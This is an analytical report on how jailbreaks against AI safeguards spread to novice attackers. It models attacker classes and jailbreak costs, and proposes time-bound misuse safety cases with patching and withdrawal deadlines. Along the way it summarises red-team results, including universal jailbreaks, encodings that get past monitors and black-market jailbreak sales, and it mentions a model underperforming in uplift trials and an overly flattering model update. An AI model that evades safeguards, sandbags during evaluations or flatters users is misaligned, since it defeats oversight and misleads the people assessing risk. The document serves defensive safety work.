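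In each case study, a fix was available at least a month before break-ins were reported. It usually came out at about the time the flaw became public. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automating an attack sets off widespread break-ins, and that disclosure matters mainly because an attack can be scripted only after the flaw is disclosed.

Exploiting the phf flaw took only a specially written web address, yet few people did so until a script existed. The script could only fetch the password file, and most reported incidents involved only that, although anyone who understood the flaw could have taken control of the whole machine. This suggests that the attackers were running a tool without knowing what it did. For novices, having a script ready to run seems to have mattered more than how easy the attack was without one.

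These are three of the worst cases, and victims chose whether to report attacks. Arbaugh and colleagues warn that reports may also have declined because administrators lost interest in old flaws. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) found that a single formula could describe how reports accumulated for all three flaws, counting from when exploitation of each began. This is encouraging for forecasting, but a formula that fits three selected flaws may not fit others.

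*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* uses a similar life cycle, but separates private exploitation, by the discoverer or a small group, from public exploitation after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras (2013) measured the private stage in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* by searching records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had appeared before the flaw they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. The private stage lasted 312 days on average and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

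After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times, and between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files appeared each day. Some of these were probably the same exploit in new packaging, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. Of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that they could match to attacks, 42% had exploits appear within 30 days of disclosure. The study covers only Symantec customers and Windows programs, and it missed about eight known cases a year, including attacks through websites. The average of 312 days is probably too low, because the records begin in 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier.

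More recent figures show exploitation starting earlier relative to the patch. Google's threat analysts put the average time between a patch and the first exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch.

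These figures are good evidence that attackers often use flaws privately before a fix exists, but weak evidence about how fast an attack reaches novices. One flaw that spies used for a year before the patch can outweigh dozens that criminals picked up afterwards, so a negative average doesn't show that unskilled attackers have become a week faster than software makers. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. Kutscher associates the trend with skilled espionage groups that target network equipment such as routers.

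Together, the software records suggest that use of an attack stays low for a long time, rises sharply when somebody publishes or packages it, and then declines slowly. Jailbreaks of hosted models probably differ both when the attack becomes public and when its use declines. Use of software attacks declines slowly because owners install patches late or never. A hosted model needs only one update, so the decline should be much steeper unless variants of the attack still work. Copies of open-weight models are like the unpatched computers of the 1990s, except that their owners may not want to fix them.

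The rise may also be steeper. It took between six days and four months for someone to turn each of the software flaws into a script, and administrators could have installed the fix in that time. Novices can use a jailbreak that consists of text to paste as soon as it is published. A jailbreak that requires skilled steering or a combination of techniques still needs something like scripting before novices can use it, so a developer that blocks it within days of disclosure may do so before most of them can.

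The uplift model could represent this curve by making the evasion cost, E(r), depend on the date. It would start at the red team's estimate, fall for a few people during private use, and fall for many when the attack is published or packaged. After the patch it would rise again, perhaps not all the way. The simulation has a single drop that applies to everyone and never reverses. This is a conservative assumption about how long the attack lasts, but it leaves out the additional people the attack attracts.

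### Inputs that nobody has measured

The evasion cost is the model input that comes closest to having been measured. Red teams record their hours, but the testers are professionals, and the total time to find one jailbreak, such as the 27 hours that Cunningham and colleagues reported, does not show how many requests are answered as the time spent increases.

Nobody has measured how long malicious novices persist, and the result is very sensitive to this input. In the example with working safeguards, the chance of finishing is 0.10 if novices persist for a mean of 30 days, 0.01 if the mean is 15 days, and 0.31 if it is 60 days. Expert estimates ranging from half to twice the 30-day figure would therefore produce risks that differ by a factor of about 30. Developers' records of banned accounts could show how long some offenders kept trying, but a ban cuts the attempt short, and a person who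 moves to another account or another company's model appears in the records to have given up.

The number of attempts per year is equally uncertain, and so is the number that publicity adds. Other researchers have the same difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the number of attackers as one of four factors in the risk from each type of cyberattack. It starts from estimates for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and experts then estimate how the factors would change as models score higher on benchmarks. This makes the assumption about the number of attackers explicit, but it still relies on expert judgement.

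Only scattered measurements of success over time exist. The model needs the full curves p_none(t) and p_pre(t), but Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial gives roughly one point on each, for tasks that resemble only part of a real attempt. Zhang notes that the results of such trials depend on their length, participants and tasks, and that people often apply them without clearly understanding the limits those choices impose. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too much on static benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, and should measure uplift directly, which here means the difference between the two curves.

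The evidence for estimating p_pre is better for hacking than for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites work showing that the chance of success in cyberattacks rises predictably with a model's capability, which would let a developer estimate p_pre for a new model from its test scores. For biology, the same paper describes uplift as ambiguous, uneven and different at each stage of the work, and finds no single test that could be used this way. It also says that a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it, which would make p_pre look lower than it is.

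There is also no measured curve for how a published jailbreak spreads, although it would be the easiest curve to obtain, because a company can count the accounts that submit a jailbreak it has recognised. No developer appears to publish such counts. Daily counts from a company's logs would show how long the exposure window lasted, what share of users obtained the attack and how publicity affected their number. They would miss people who used an altered version that the search did not recognise, and they would not separate curious users from dangerous ones.

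## Defining attacker classes by the best public attack

A developer estimating how hard its safeguards are to evade has to decide which attacker to consider. Developers usually describe that attacker by skill, money and time, none of which changes when someone else posts a working jailbreak.

### Skill, money and time

Clymer and colleagues write their safety case for a novice, or "lone wolf", who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Companies usually describe attackers less exactly, although Magic's policy gives a time limit and a sum of money. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) ties the company's High risk level in biology and chemistry to novices who would need help to make and release a known threat, and adds a separate concern about experts. In cybersecurity, OpenAI aims its safeguards partly at "moderately skilled,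 low-resourced" people who attack many weakly defended targets at once.

Descriptions of an attacker's skill nearly always refer to subject knowledge, so developers tend to assume that someone who knows no virology can't jailbreak a model either. Adding attack skill to the description would not solve the problem, because a person with no attack skill can paste a copied prompt or load a saved file like bandcampro's.

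An attacker's budget is a misleading limit if a developer compares it with the cost of finding an attack instead of the cost of copying one. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At a hypothetical dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, far beyond any novice's budget. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks against the safeguards of the time, and OpenAI's later changes cut that to zero. If that jailbreak had leaked before those changes, a novice could have used it for the price of the queries.

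Classifying attackers by how much time they have fails in a similar way, because anyone who receives a copy of a universal jailbreak saves the hours of coaxing that were supposed to stop them. OpenAI concentrates more on blocking universal jailbreaks than on those that work on a single task, because a serious cyberattack with an agent takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges and the attacker might need a new jailbreak for each. Suppose a single refusal ends the attempt and each step has a 95% chance of getting through. An attack of 100 steps then succeeds 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak that works on 99.9% of steps raises that to about 90%.

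### The best attack within a budget

The alternative is to define a class by its budget and its subject skill, and to measure its attack ability instead of assuming it. A class's attack ability on a given date is the best attack that a member could obtain and run within the budget on that date. In symbols,

A(B, t) = the largest s(x, t) among all attacks x for which c(x, t) ≤ B

Here B is the budget in money and working time, and t is the date. The cost c(x, t) is the money and working time a member would spend to find, buy, set up and run attack x on that date. The score s(x, t) is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the attack gets that day's version of the system to answer.

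An attack's cost has to include the skills that the attacker class lacks. If an attack needs a programmer, the cost includes the programmer's wages, and if the attacker can't hire one at any price, the attack is out of reach. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took UK AISI months to develop, but a successful run cost about $210 to $330. Suppose a specialist's work costs $15,000 a month and development takes four months. The attack would then cost more than $60,000, which exceeds a $30,000 budget. If somebody published a working program, the cost would fall to a few hundred dollars plus replacement accounts, and everyone with $30,000 could use the attack that day. UK AISI withheld its code and some details to reduce this risk.

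The formula does not include subject expertise, so a virologist and a hobbyist with the same budget have the same attack ability. Their difference in expertise belongs in another part of Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, the curve for the chance of success with an unguarded assistant. Attack ability determines the evasion cost, so a leaked jailbreak lowers that cost for both people, but the virologist still gets more out of the answers.

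### Three attackers

The table applies the definition to two models in July 2026. The specialist has the same budget as the $30,000 attacker, plus the skill to invent attacks.

| Attacker | Attacks within reach | Chance of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 | Chance of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 and a weekend | Posted prompts, free tools, a cheap paid service | About 80%, with a toolkit like FAR.AI's | Small, on the public evidence |
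| $30,000 and several months | Also large automated searches, private sellers and hired help | Nearly certain | Unknown, and possibly high |
| Specialist | Also attacks that nobody else has | Nearly certain | High for hacking requests |

The figure for $100 comes from the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search at about $58. If each try is independent, the chance of success within a budget is 1 − e^(−budget/average cost), or about 82% for $100. The chance is lower if the attacker must also pay to confirm that the jailbreak is reliable. The estimate also assumes that he has FAR.AI's toolkit, which is not public, so for now he would have to use whatever prompts and programs he could find in a weekend.

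The $30,000 attacker is harder to rule out than the leaderboard's results for the strongest models suggest. FAR.AI put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 at $14,200 or more. If the average were exactly $14,200, the same formula would give a $30,000 attacker an 88% chance of finding one.

Much stronger assurance would take a much larger test. By the rule of three, a tester who spends S dollars and finds no successful attack can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/S per dollar. To show that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester must spend about 58 times the attacker's budget, because 3/S multiplied by that budget must be below about 0.051. For a $30,000 budget, that is about $1.75 million for each model. Even that test would cover only the kind of attack the tester ran.

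### Red teams with a novice's resources

Experts who work only from their own ideas won't learn what a novice could copy or buy. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their hypothetical red team search the internet and social media, use other AI models, hire crowd workers and buy jailbreaks on black markets, all on a novice's budget. If somebody posts a jailbreak, the testers should be able to find it as quickly as an attacker would. They also need to know at least as much about the safeguards as novices will. A developer that plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch should give it to the testers beforehand.

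The same developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards. It pays them a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, drops the weakest performers, and gives them no shares, since a shareholder might want the model to pass the tests. The team therefore has a specialist's skill but a novice's resources. This is a cautious way to represent novices, but the results mix attacks a novice could obtain with attacks only an expert could invent. The testers could separate the two by recording whether they found, bought or invented each successful attack.

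The grading rules determine whether testers' knowledge of the subject affects the result. Clymer and colleagues consider penalising testers for each wrong answer, because a novice who acted on one would lose time, but this would favour testers who know the subject. In their main version, testers see a score for each submission and can try again after five minutes. The grader in effect supplies the subject knowledge, so the result mostly reflects skill at attacking the model. They also describe a stricter option, which is to tell testers the correct answer in advance and ask them to get the model to produce it.

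The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them. Each purchase establishes the cost used in the definition and provides an example for the next patch. It also pays the seller, who can keep selling the same jailbreak to others until the patch arrives.

Before release, the only public attacks available for testing are ones written for earlier models, because nobody outside the company and its testers can attack the new one. A prompt that fails in these tests may work after the public has spent a week modifying it. Clymer and colleagues keep the red team working after release, for months if necessary, so that it sees new attacks as they appear.

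### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard in July 2026. Developers meet it by deploying reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a list of widely accessible jailbreak techniques and their combinations. No version of these attacks that a tester knows of or can readily discover should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI considers this fair because several companies already run the necessary defences and have described them publicly. It says a model that fails has a weakness that better engineering could have prevented, but it does not claim that a model that passes is secure.

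The standard comes close to testing against the $100 attacker, since most of the techniques are public. Using techniques instead of exact prompts also helps with the timing problem, because it approximates what the public will probably try on a new model. But FAR.AI's program combines the techniques more systematically than a person with a free weekend would, so in that respect it simulates a stronger attacker.

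In other respects the test is too easy to pass. FAR.AI left out tools that adapt to the target's responses because of their cost, but acknowledges that such a search is affordable for a handful of prompts. An attacker with one project can pick one model and can already download such tools, including the open-source one that the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used. A novice may therefore be able to afford attacks that are too expensive for a tester.

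FAR.AI also ran most of the models at high reasoning settings, which generally make them harder to jailbreak, and calls this a conservative choice. It avoids exaggerating a model's weakness, but it can understate the risk because an attacker would choose whichever setting was easiest to break. FAR.AI screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting first, so the choice matters less for these two models, which did best.

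### How quickly experts break the same safeguards

The UK's AISI provides the best public record of what a specialist can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, gives several comparisons of the time the team needed in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The table adds two tests from 2026.

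| System | Harmful requests | Time the experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biology | 10 minutes, with a known public attack |
| A leading model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours, with a new attack |
| One model, tested on different subjects | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
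| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The attack that experts used to jailbreak the first model in ten minutes was already public, so a novice who found it could attack that model as well as a specialist could. The seven-hour attack was new, so novices could not use it unless somebody published it or found it independently. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. That is probably right, but a novice could copy the attack in minutes once it was published.

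Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack, which supports his view. A more capable model can be easier to break. If it understands an encoding that the monitoring model doesn't, an attacker can use that encoding to get past the monitor.

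The gap between experts and the public also depends on the developer. Davies' team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some developers and about five hours for those from others. Open-weight models have improved much less.

AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, including some that kept an agent working on finding and exploiting software flaws. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the ones it received, and AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

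In July 2026, by contrast, FAR.AI used mostly public techniques and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are the clearest available sign of a gap between expert and public attacks on one family of models, but differences between the tests probably make the gap look larger than it is. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor, knew the exact wording of its policy and saw at once when a classifier had flagged them. An outside specialist has none of this and would need longer. FAR.AI also tested after OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks, and only in chat, while AISI's tests included agents.

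Hours are also a crude measure, as Davies acknowledges. His team has become better at attacking over two years, and he says it responds to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated methods. If the testers had not improved, the later models would probably have taken them longer, so the times understate how much safeguards have improved. The times are a better guide to how specialists and safeguards compared when each test was run.

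### Attacks that are private or hard to find

A red team can't count attacks it never sees. The definition rightly excludes a jailbreak that one person keeps secret from the novice's ability, because the novice can't get it. Attacks shared on invitation-only Discord servers or through small paid services are harder to classify, because a determined novice may be able to get them and a red team may overlook them.

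A developer could add a margin by treating any attack that experts find within, say, 40 hours as already public. By that rule, most of the systems in the table would count as broken for novices in at least one subject, which is too harsh on a company that fixes such attacks before they spread. A narrower margin would count only attacks that experts find without inside information. Either choice is somewhat arbitrary, because nobody has measured how often private attacks reach novices or how long that takes. Still, testing with experts shows how bad a leak would be, and a margin makes the developer's assumption about leaks explicit.

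The opposite worry is that the definition assumes every novice uses the best attack, when most would settle for a worse one. Shen and colleagues found in 2023 tests that some obscure prompts worked better than the popular ones. Suppose the best public attack gets 90% of requests answered but only 2% of novices find it, while the rest use one that gets 5% answered. On average, novices would get about 7% of their requests answered. That average is a reasonable summary for a nuisance such as spam, but for a harm that a single person could cause, the 20 novices in every 1,000 who have the better attack matter far more.

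Counting search time against the budget excludes attacks that nobody could find within it, but doesn't show how many people would find the others. Researchers could measure this by giving people without attack skill $100 and a weekend to find an attack that works on harmless test questions, then recording how many succeed and which attacks they use. This would estimate the share of the class that finds each attack, instead of only identifying the best attack available to it.

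### A measure that falls after each patch

An attacker class's attack ability falls when the developer blocks the best public attack and rises when somebody posts another. The definition of the class stays the same, since its budget and subject skill have not changed, but a single measurement of its attack ability is unreliable. If a public attack works for three days in every 30, a test on a random day has a 90% chance of missing it. A developer that tested just after each patch would always get results that made its model look safer than it is.

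The developer could instead report the highest value over a fixed period, such as the past 90 days, along with how many days the attack worked. The highest value alone would not distinguish a three-day lapse from a three-month one. For a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the value can only stay the same or rise, because the developer cannot patch that copy and old attacks keep working as new ones appear.

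### When one class absorbs the others

If the best attack on a model is public and free, all three attackers are equally able to get past that model's safeguards at that time, so the definition can count a beginner as a specialist. The attackers still differ in subject skill, equipment and persistence, and a developer can still measure those differences.

Hired help is a more serious problem for the $30,000 class. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, an expert would cost $1,400 for seven hours and $20,000 for 100, so a novice with $30,000 could afford a specialist's attack ability. The novice would still have to find a willing specialist and would struggle to tell a real one from a fraud. These obstacles are hard to measure, and a sum of money doesn't capture them.

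Bug bounties raise the price of a jailbreak sold to a single buyer, but not the price of copies sold to many. A person who can claim $50,000 from OpenAI for a universal biology jailbreak has little reason to sell it to one novice for $30,000, but could also earn $50,000 by selling it to 500 people for $100 each. Buyers with very small budgets can therefore pay together for an attack that none of them could afford to commission alone.

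This is why it makes sense for Clymer and colleagues to test with experts. Once a class of attackers can afford to hire a specialist, the developer should assume it can get whatever a specialist can find within that budget, unless there is good evidence that nobody is selling attacks. The best public attack is then a useful separate measure mainly for people with very little money, who are also the largest group.

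## A misuse safety argument that allows for improving attackers

If a stranger can raise every novice's attack ability by posting a jailbreak, testing safeguards before release is not enough. The developer also has to show that it would notice the change and respond in time. Clymer and colleagues build their example safety case around this requirement. They claim that if someone breaks the safeguards, the developer will correct the problem before the expected harm passes a threshold, T. The developer sets T by turning the risk levels in its safety policy into a number, such as expected deaths per year.

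### The claims in order

The safety case is a hierarchy in which the lower claims support the higher ones.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | How time affects it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant adds less than T in expected large-scale harm | Holds only while the claims below hold |
| C1 | The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm | A model update or new tool could open another route |
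| C2 | Risk along that route stays below T if the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its policies | Depends on the next three claims |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise | A promise about future conduct |
| C2.2 | Evaluations give a cautious estimate of risk one month ahead | The evidence ages as attacks improve |
| C2.3 | That estimate is currently below T | Needs recalculating whenever the evidence changes |
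| C3 | The safeguards stay in place and keep working | Covers the whole deployment |

Most of the testing supports C2.2. The developer has to show that the test requests resemble a real attacker's, that the tested safeguards match the deployed ones, that the testers are more competent than novices, and that the model behaves the same in tests as with customers. It also needs cautious estimates of the effect of account bans and of today's risk. Finally, it needs a cautious estimate of the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the only one of the three estimates that covers an attack nobody has found yet.

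The paper's summary and its full safety case differ on when the month allowed for correction begins. In the summary, it begins when the developer sees risk rising towards T. In the full safety case, it begins when the developer finds risk already above T, so the developer could keep its promise while the risk stayed too high for a month. The policies show that the summary has the intended version.

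C3 is also weaker in the full safety case, where the developer asserts only that it will keep or improve the safeguards, not that they will keep working. The evidence is the developer's own commitment and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But someone who publishes a jailbreak doesn't remove any safeguards, because every classifier still runs but misses the attack. Only continued testing can show whether the safeguards still work.

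### The policies, the bounty and the patches

The developer follows three policies. Before release, it tests the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, and it releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T. While the model is available, the developer keeps testing the safeguards with a red team that has a novice's resources. If it predicts from a test that risk will exceed T, it improves the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

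Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing because a developer that tests only at intervals has to guess what happens in between. AISI calls the result of continuous testing a continuous signal of risk. The one-month limit is arbitrary and stands in for a developer's cautious estimate of how long it will need.

The jailbreak bounty, which can include buying attacks on black markets, helps the developer notice new attacks sooner, and the 24-hour patching cycle helps it fix them sooner. The developer trains its safeguards on the red team's attacks only through this cycle, as it would with anyone else's, because extra training on them could produce safeguards that stop only this team. For the same reason, the people who build the safeguards don't see the test requests.

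If a red team rarely finds jailbreaks, the developer has few chances to measure how well its patches work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making edited versions of each jailbreak and giving one to each member of the red team. With 20 members, one discovery would then give the developer 20 measurements of how much an attacker gains before the developer patches the jailbreak.

### How fast the developer has to respond

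These measures keep risk below the threshold only if

time to notice + time to fix or restrict access < time from publication to unacceptable risk

The right-hand side is how long the risk would take to reach T if the developer did nothing. If a patch fails, the developer still has to restrict access, so the left-hand side has to include the days spent on the patch. Suppose risk would reach T 90 days after publication and restricting access takes one day. The developer then has to give up on patching by day 89, even if a fix seems close.

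Clymer and colleagues compare their simulation's three-month delay with the one month allowed for correction, but they leave out the time the developer needs to notice the jailbreak. Their figures leave about two months for this, which is generous for a prompt on a popular forum but may not be enough for one that a small private group uses carefully.

The forecast has the same gap. If the developer takes ten days to notice an attack and 30 to correct the deployment, it needs a 40-day forecast. The worst-case estimate covers "1+ months", which allows for this, but C2.3 requires only the one-month forecast to be below T.

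Average times can also mislead. Suppose noticing takes ten days on average, with the same chance of noticing each day, and correction always takes 15 days. If the risk becomes unacceptable after 30 days, the average response finishes five days early. But the developer misses the deadline whenever noticing takes more than 15 days, which happens about 22% of the time. With a 90-day deadline, it would be late about once in 1,800 cases. The developer should therefore use a slow but plausible time to notice instead of the average.

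The table applies the condition to two invented projects that use the same jailbreak.

| | Months of laboratory work | Days of hacking with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk becomes unacceptable after | 90 days | 3 days |
| Developer notices after | 10 days | 10 days |
| Developer tries to patch for | 14 days | Does not try |
| Developer restricts access in | 1 day | 1 day |
| Response complete after | 25 days | 11 days |

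The developer has 65 days to spare in the laboratory case but is eight days late in the hacking case, although it restricted access as soon as it knew. A faster patch wouldn't help, because the risk became unacceptable a week before anyone noticed the attack.

If the harm takes only hours, the patching schedule alone can violate the condition. Suppose risk becomes unacceptable after six hours, and the developer notices the attack immediately but ships updates once a day. The next update is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24 hours away, so it comes too late three times in four.

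Clymer and colleagues leave harms this fast to future work. They warn that their approach works less well when there are many routes to harm, as in hacking, because a set of test requests can't easily represent them all. They suggest testing a route that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with that route, they probably can't get help with the others, but the developer would need evidence for that inference.

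For harms that happen quickly, the developer has to act before anyone publishes an attack. It can offer the riskiest abilities only to verified customers from the first day. A public jailbreak then gives unverified users much less, and the developer doesn't depend on noticing it within hours.

### Dates, triggers and the power to withdraw

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to keep revisiting a safety case, but they give theirs no expiry date. Without one, an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer still stands behind its argument or just hasn't reviewed it recently. A developer could fix this by recording a few more things.

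The record should give the date and source of each attack the developer tested, including whether testers found, bought or invented it, and the exact version of the model and safeguards. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the summary in the model card didn't mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the card would have assumed that the tests covered the released version.

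The record should also list events that reopen the argument before it expires. The AI Security Institute's similar list for deciding when to retest a model includes significant updates, new tools such as web search, new agent software from third parties, and new ways to get past safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking how well detection systems perform, how sophisticated attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed.

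The bounty gives a developer another trigger for reopening the safety argument. If the black-market price of a universal jailbreak falls from $80,000 to $20,000, a novice with $30,000 can now afford it, even if the model hasn't changed. The developer should also reopen the argument after a failed drill, because the failure shows that the assumed response time was wrong.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that its work on safeguards became more urgent because of an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cyber capability. Neither was a jailbreak, but each could undermine an assumption in a misuse safety case.

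How soon the argument should expire depends on how quickly its evidence goes out of date. Suppose a developer finds from its records that public attacks strong enough to change its conclusions appear at random, once every 60 days on average. If the developer tests and finds no such attack, the probability that none has appeared *d* days later is e^(−*d*/60), which is 79% after two weeks and 61% after a month. To keep this probability above 90%, the developer would have to repeat the test every six days.

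Other parts of the argument last longer. A comparison with the best open-weight model might need an update every few months, and expert judgements about how long novices persist might last a year. Each part could have its own expiry date, and the whole argument would expire on the earliest one. The developer also needs a default that takes effect on that date, such as stricter classifier settings or access for verified customers only, so that it can't let the argument expire and carry on as before.

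Finally, the record should list who can withdraw access, which parts of the service they can switch off, and how long withdrawing access took in the last drill. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. Drills can also measure how many days monitoring staff take to notice a new jailbreak. For example, a tester could quietly use one from ordinary accounts on harmless test questions.

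### What developers promise after release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closest to recommending this. It advises developers to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release. Its list of safeguards includes "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. In the last of its five steps, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that its safeguards meet their requirements and will continue to. The guidance also describes the value of outside review of that justification and of publishing a redacted version. It sets no interval for reassessment, so a developer could follow it by testing weekly or yearly.

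According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4 explains why the remaining risk was low enough and sets out ongoing operating requirements for keeping the safeguards effective. These requirements are something like a list of conditions for the safety argument. If Anthropic stopped meeting one, an outsider who knew this could conclude that the argument no longer applied. Requirements about Anthropic's own conduct wouldn't cover a new attack that worked while Anthropic still met all of them.

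OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, commits the company to confirming internally and showing externally that its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards" as part of this process. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Safeguards Report with each new model launch. These reports would be most up to date on launch day, before outsiders have had time to attack the model.

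In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the 2025 version clearly better than the one before. But it complained that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, which makes the policy a weak commitment. A promise to reassess has the same weakness if the company doesn't define what result would count as failure.

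Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out how the company will detect that a model has reached a dangerous capability level and how it will then reduce the risk. This works well for a model that becomes more capable, but a published jailbreak can raise the risk from a model whose capabilities haven't changed, so a developer also needs a trigger based on attacks. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it considers Gemini 3.0 Pro, not the later 3.1 Pro, its last "new" flagship model for the framework's purposes. If full reports come only with new flagships, the evidence in them can be many months old.

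These promises may come to matter more in law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly include such policies in their reporting requirements. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. A regulator could check a dated commitment far more easily than an open-ended one.

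A developer also has to be able to restrict access quickly. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had tested rolling a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI replied that it can roll models back quickly and restrict what they can do, and that it rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after an update made the model too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a successful test within the past year and at least one live emergency drill. Both answers are self-reported. Rolling back a model doesn't help if the jailbreak also works on the earlier version.

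### Objections to the argument

Most of the numbers are expert guesses, including the time until risk becomes unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, that developers can choose cautious values, and that people should treat the result with care where it depends heavily on the model's details.

They also warn that overly cautious evaluations can end up "crying wolf". A developer that doubled its best estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each success would report eight times the risk it expected. If it kept restricting its model because of such figures, its managers would soon stop believing them.

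The response-time condition makes part of the problem easier, because a developer can use drills to measure how quickly it responds. If its response takes at most 25 days, the experts only have to judge whether risk could become unacceptable sooner than that. They may disagree about whether it would take 60 days or 200 without affecting the conclusion. But if their estimates range from 10 days to 40, the drills don't settle whether the developer can respond in time, and it needs to respond faster or restrict access in advance.

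Commercial pressure is harder to answer, because the safety case's only evidence that the developer will correct the deployment within a month is the developer's own policy of doing so. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their red lines, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Withdrawing a model from sale may be harder than pausing, because customers have already paid for the model and built products on it. OpenAI could easily undo its GPT-4o update because it had an earlier version to offer instead, and Anthropic's full suspension of Fable 5 followed a government order.

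A developer can make its promise more believable by making withdrawal cheaper. Blocking biology answers for unverified accounts would lose much less revenue than shutting down the whole model, so managers would be more likely to approve it. Giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for sales would also help. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. An outside auditor with access to the drill results could check whether the promise was realistic, though only the company or a government could carry out the withdrawal.

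A developer also can't take back answers it has already given. If an attacker's project takes 140 days but he can ask all his questions in the first two, the developer has only those two days to respond. The deadline in the condition should therefore be the last moment at which cutting off access would still keep risk below T, which may be long before any harm occurs.

Clymer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that a novice can use only a few answers a day, which is much less plausible for hacking than for laboratory work. The developer can also search its stored conversations for an attack once it knows what to look for, ban the accounts that used it and report the worst cases to the police. These steps may stop someone who already has the answers, but they work much less well against someone using a stolen account.

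The last objection is that a developer can't patch a rival's weaker model. The safety case covers only what one assistant adds, so a novice who gets help elsewhere doesn't count against it. The Decoder reports that, under its policy, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase.

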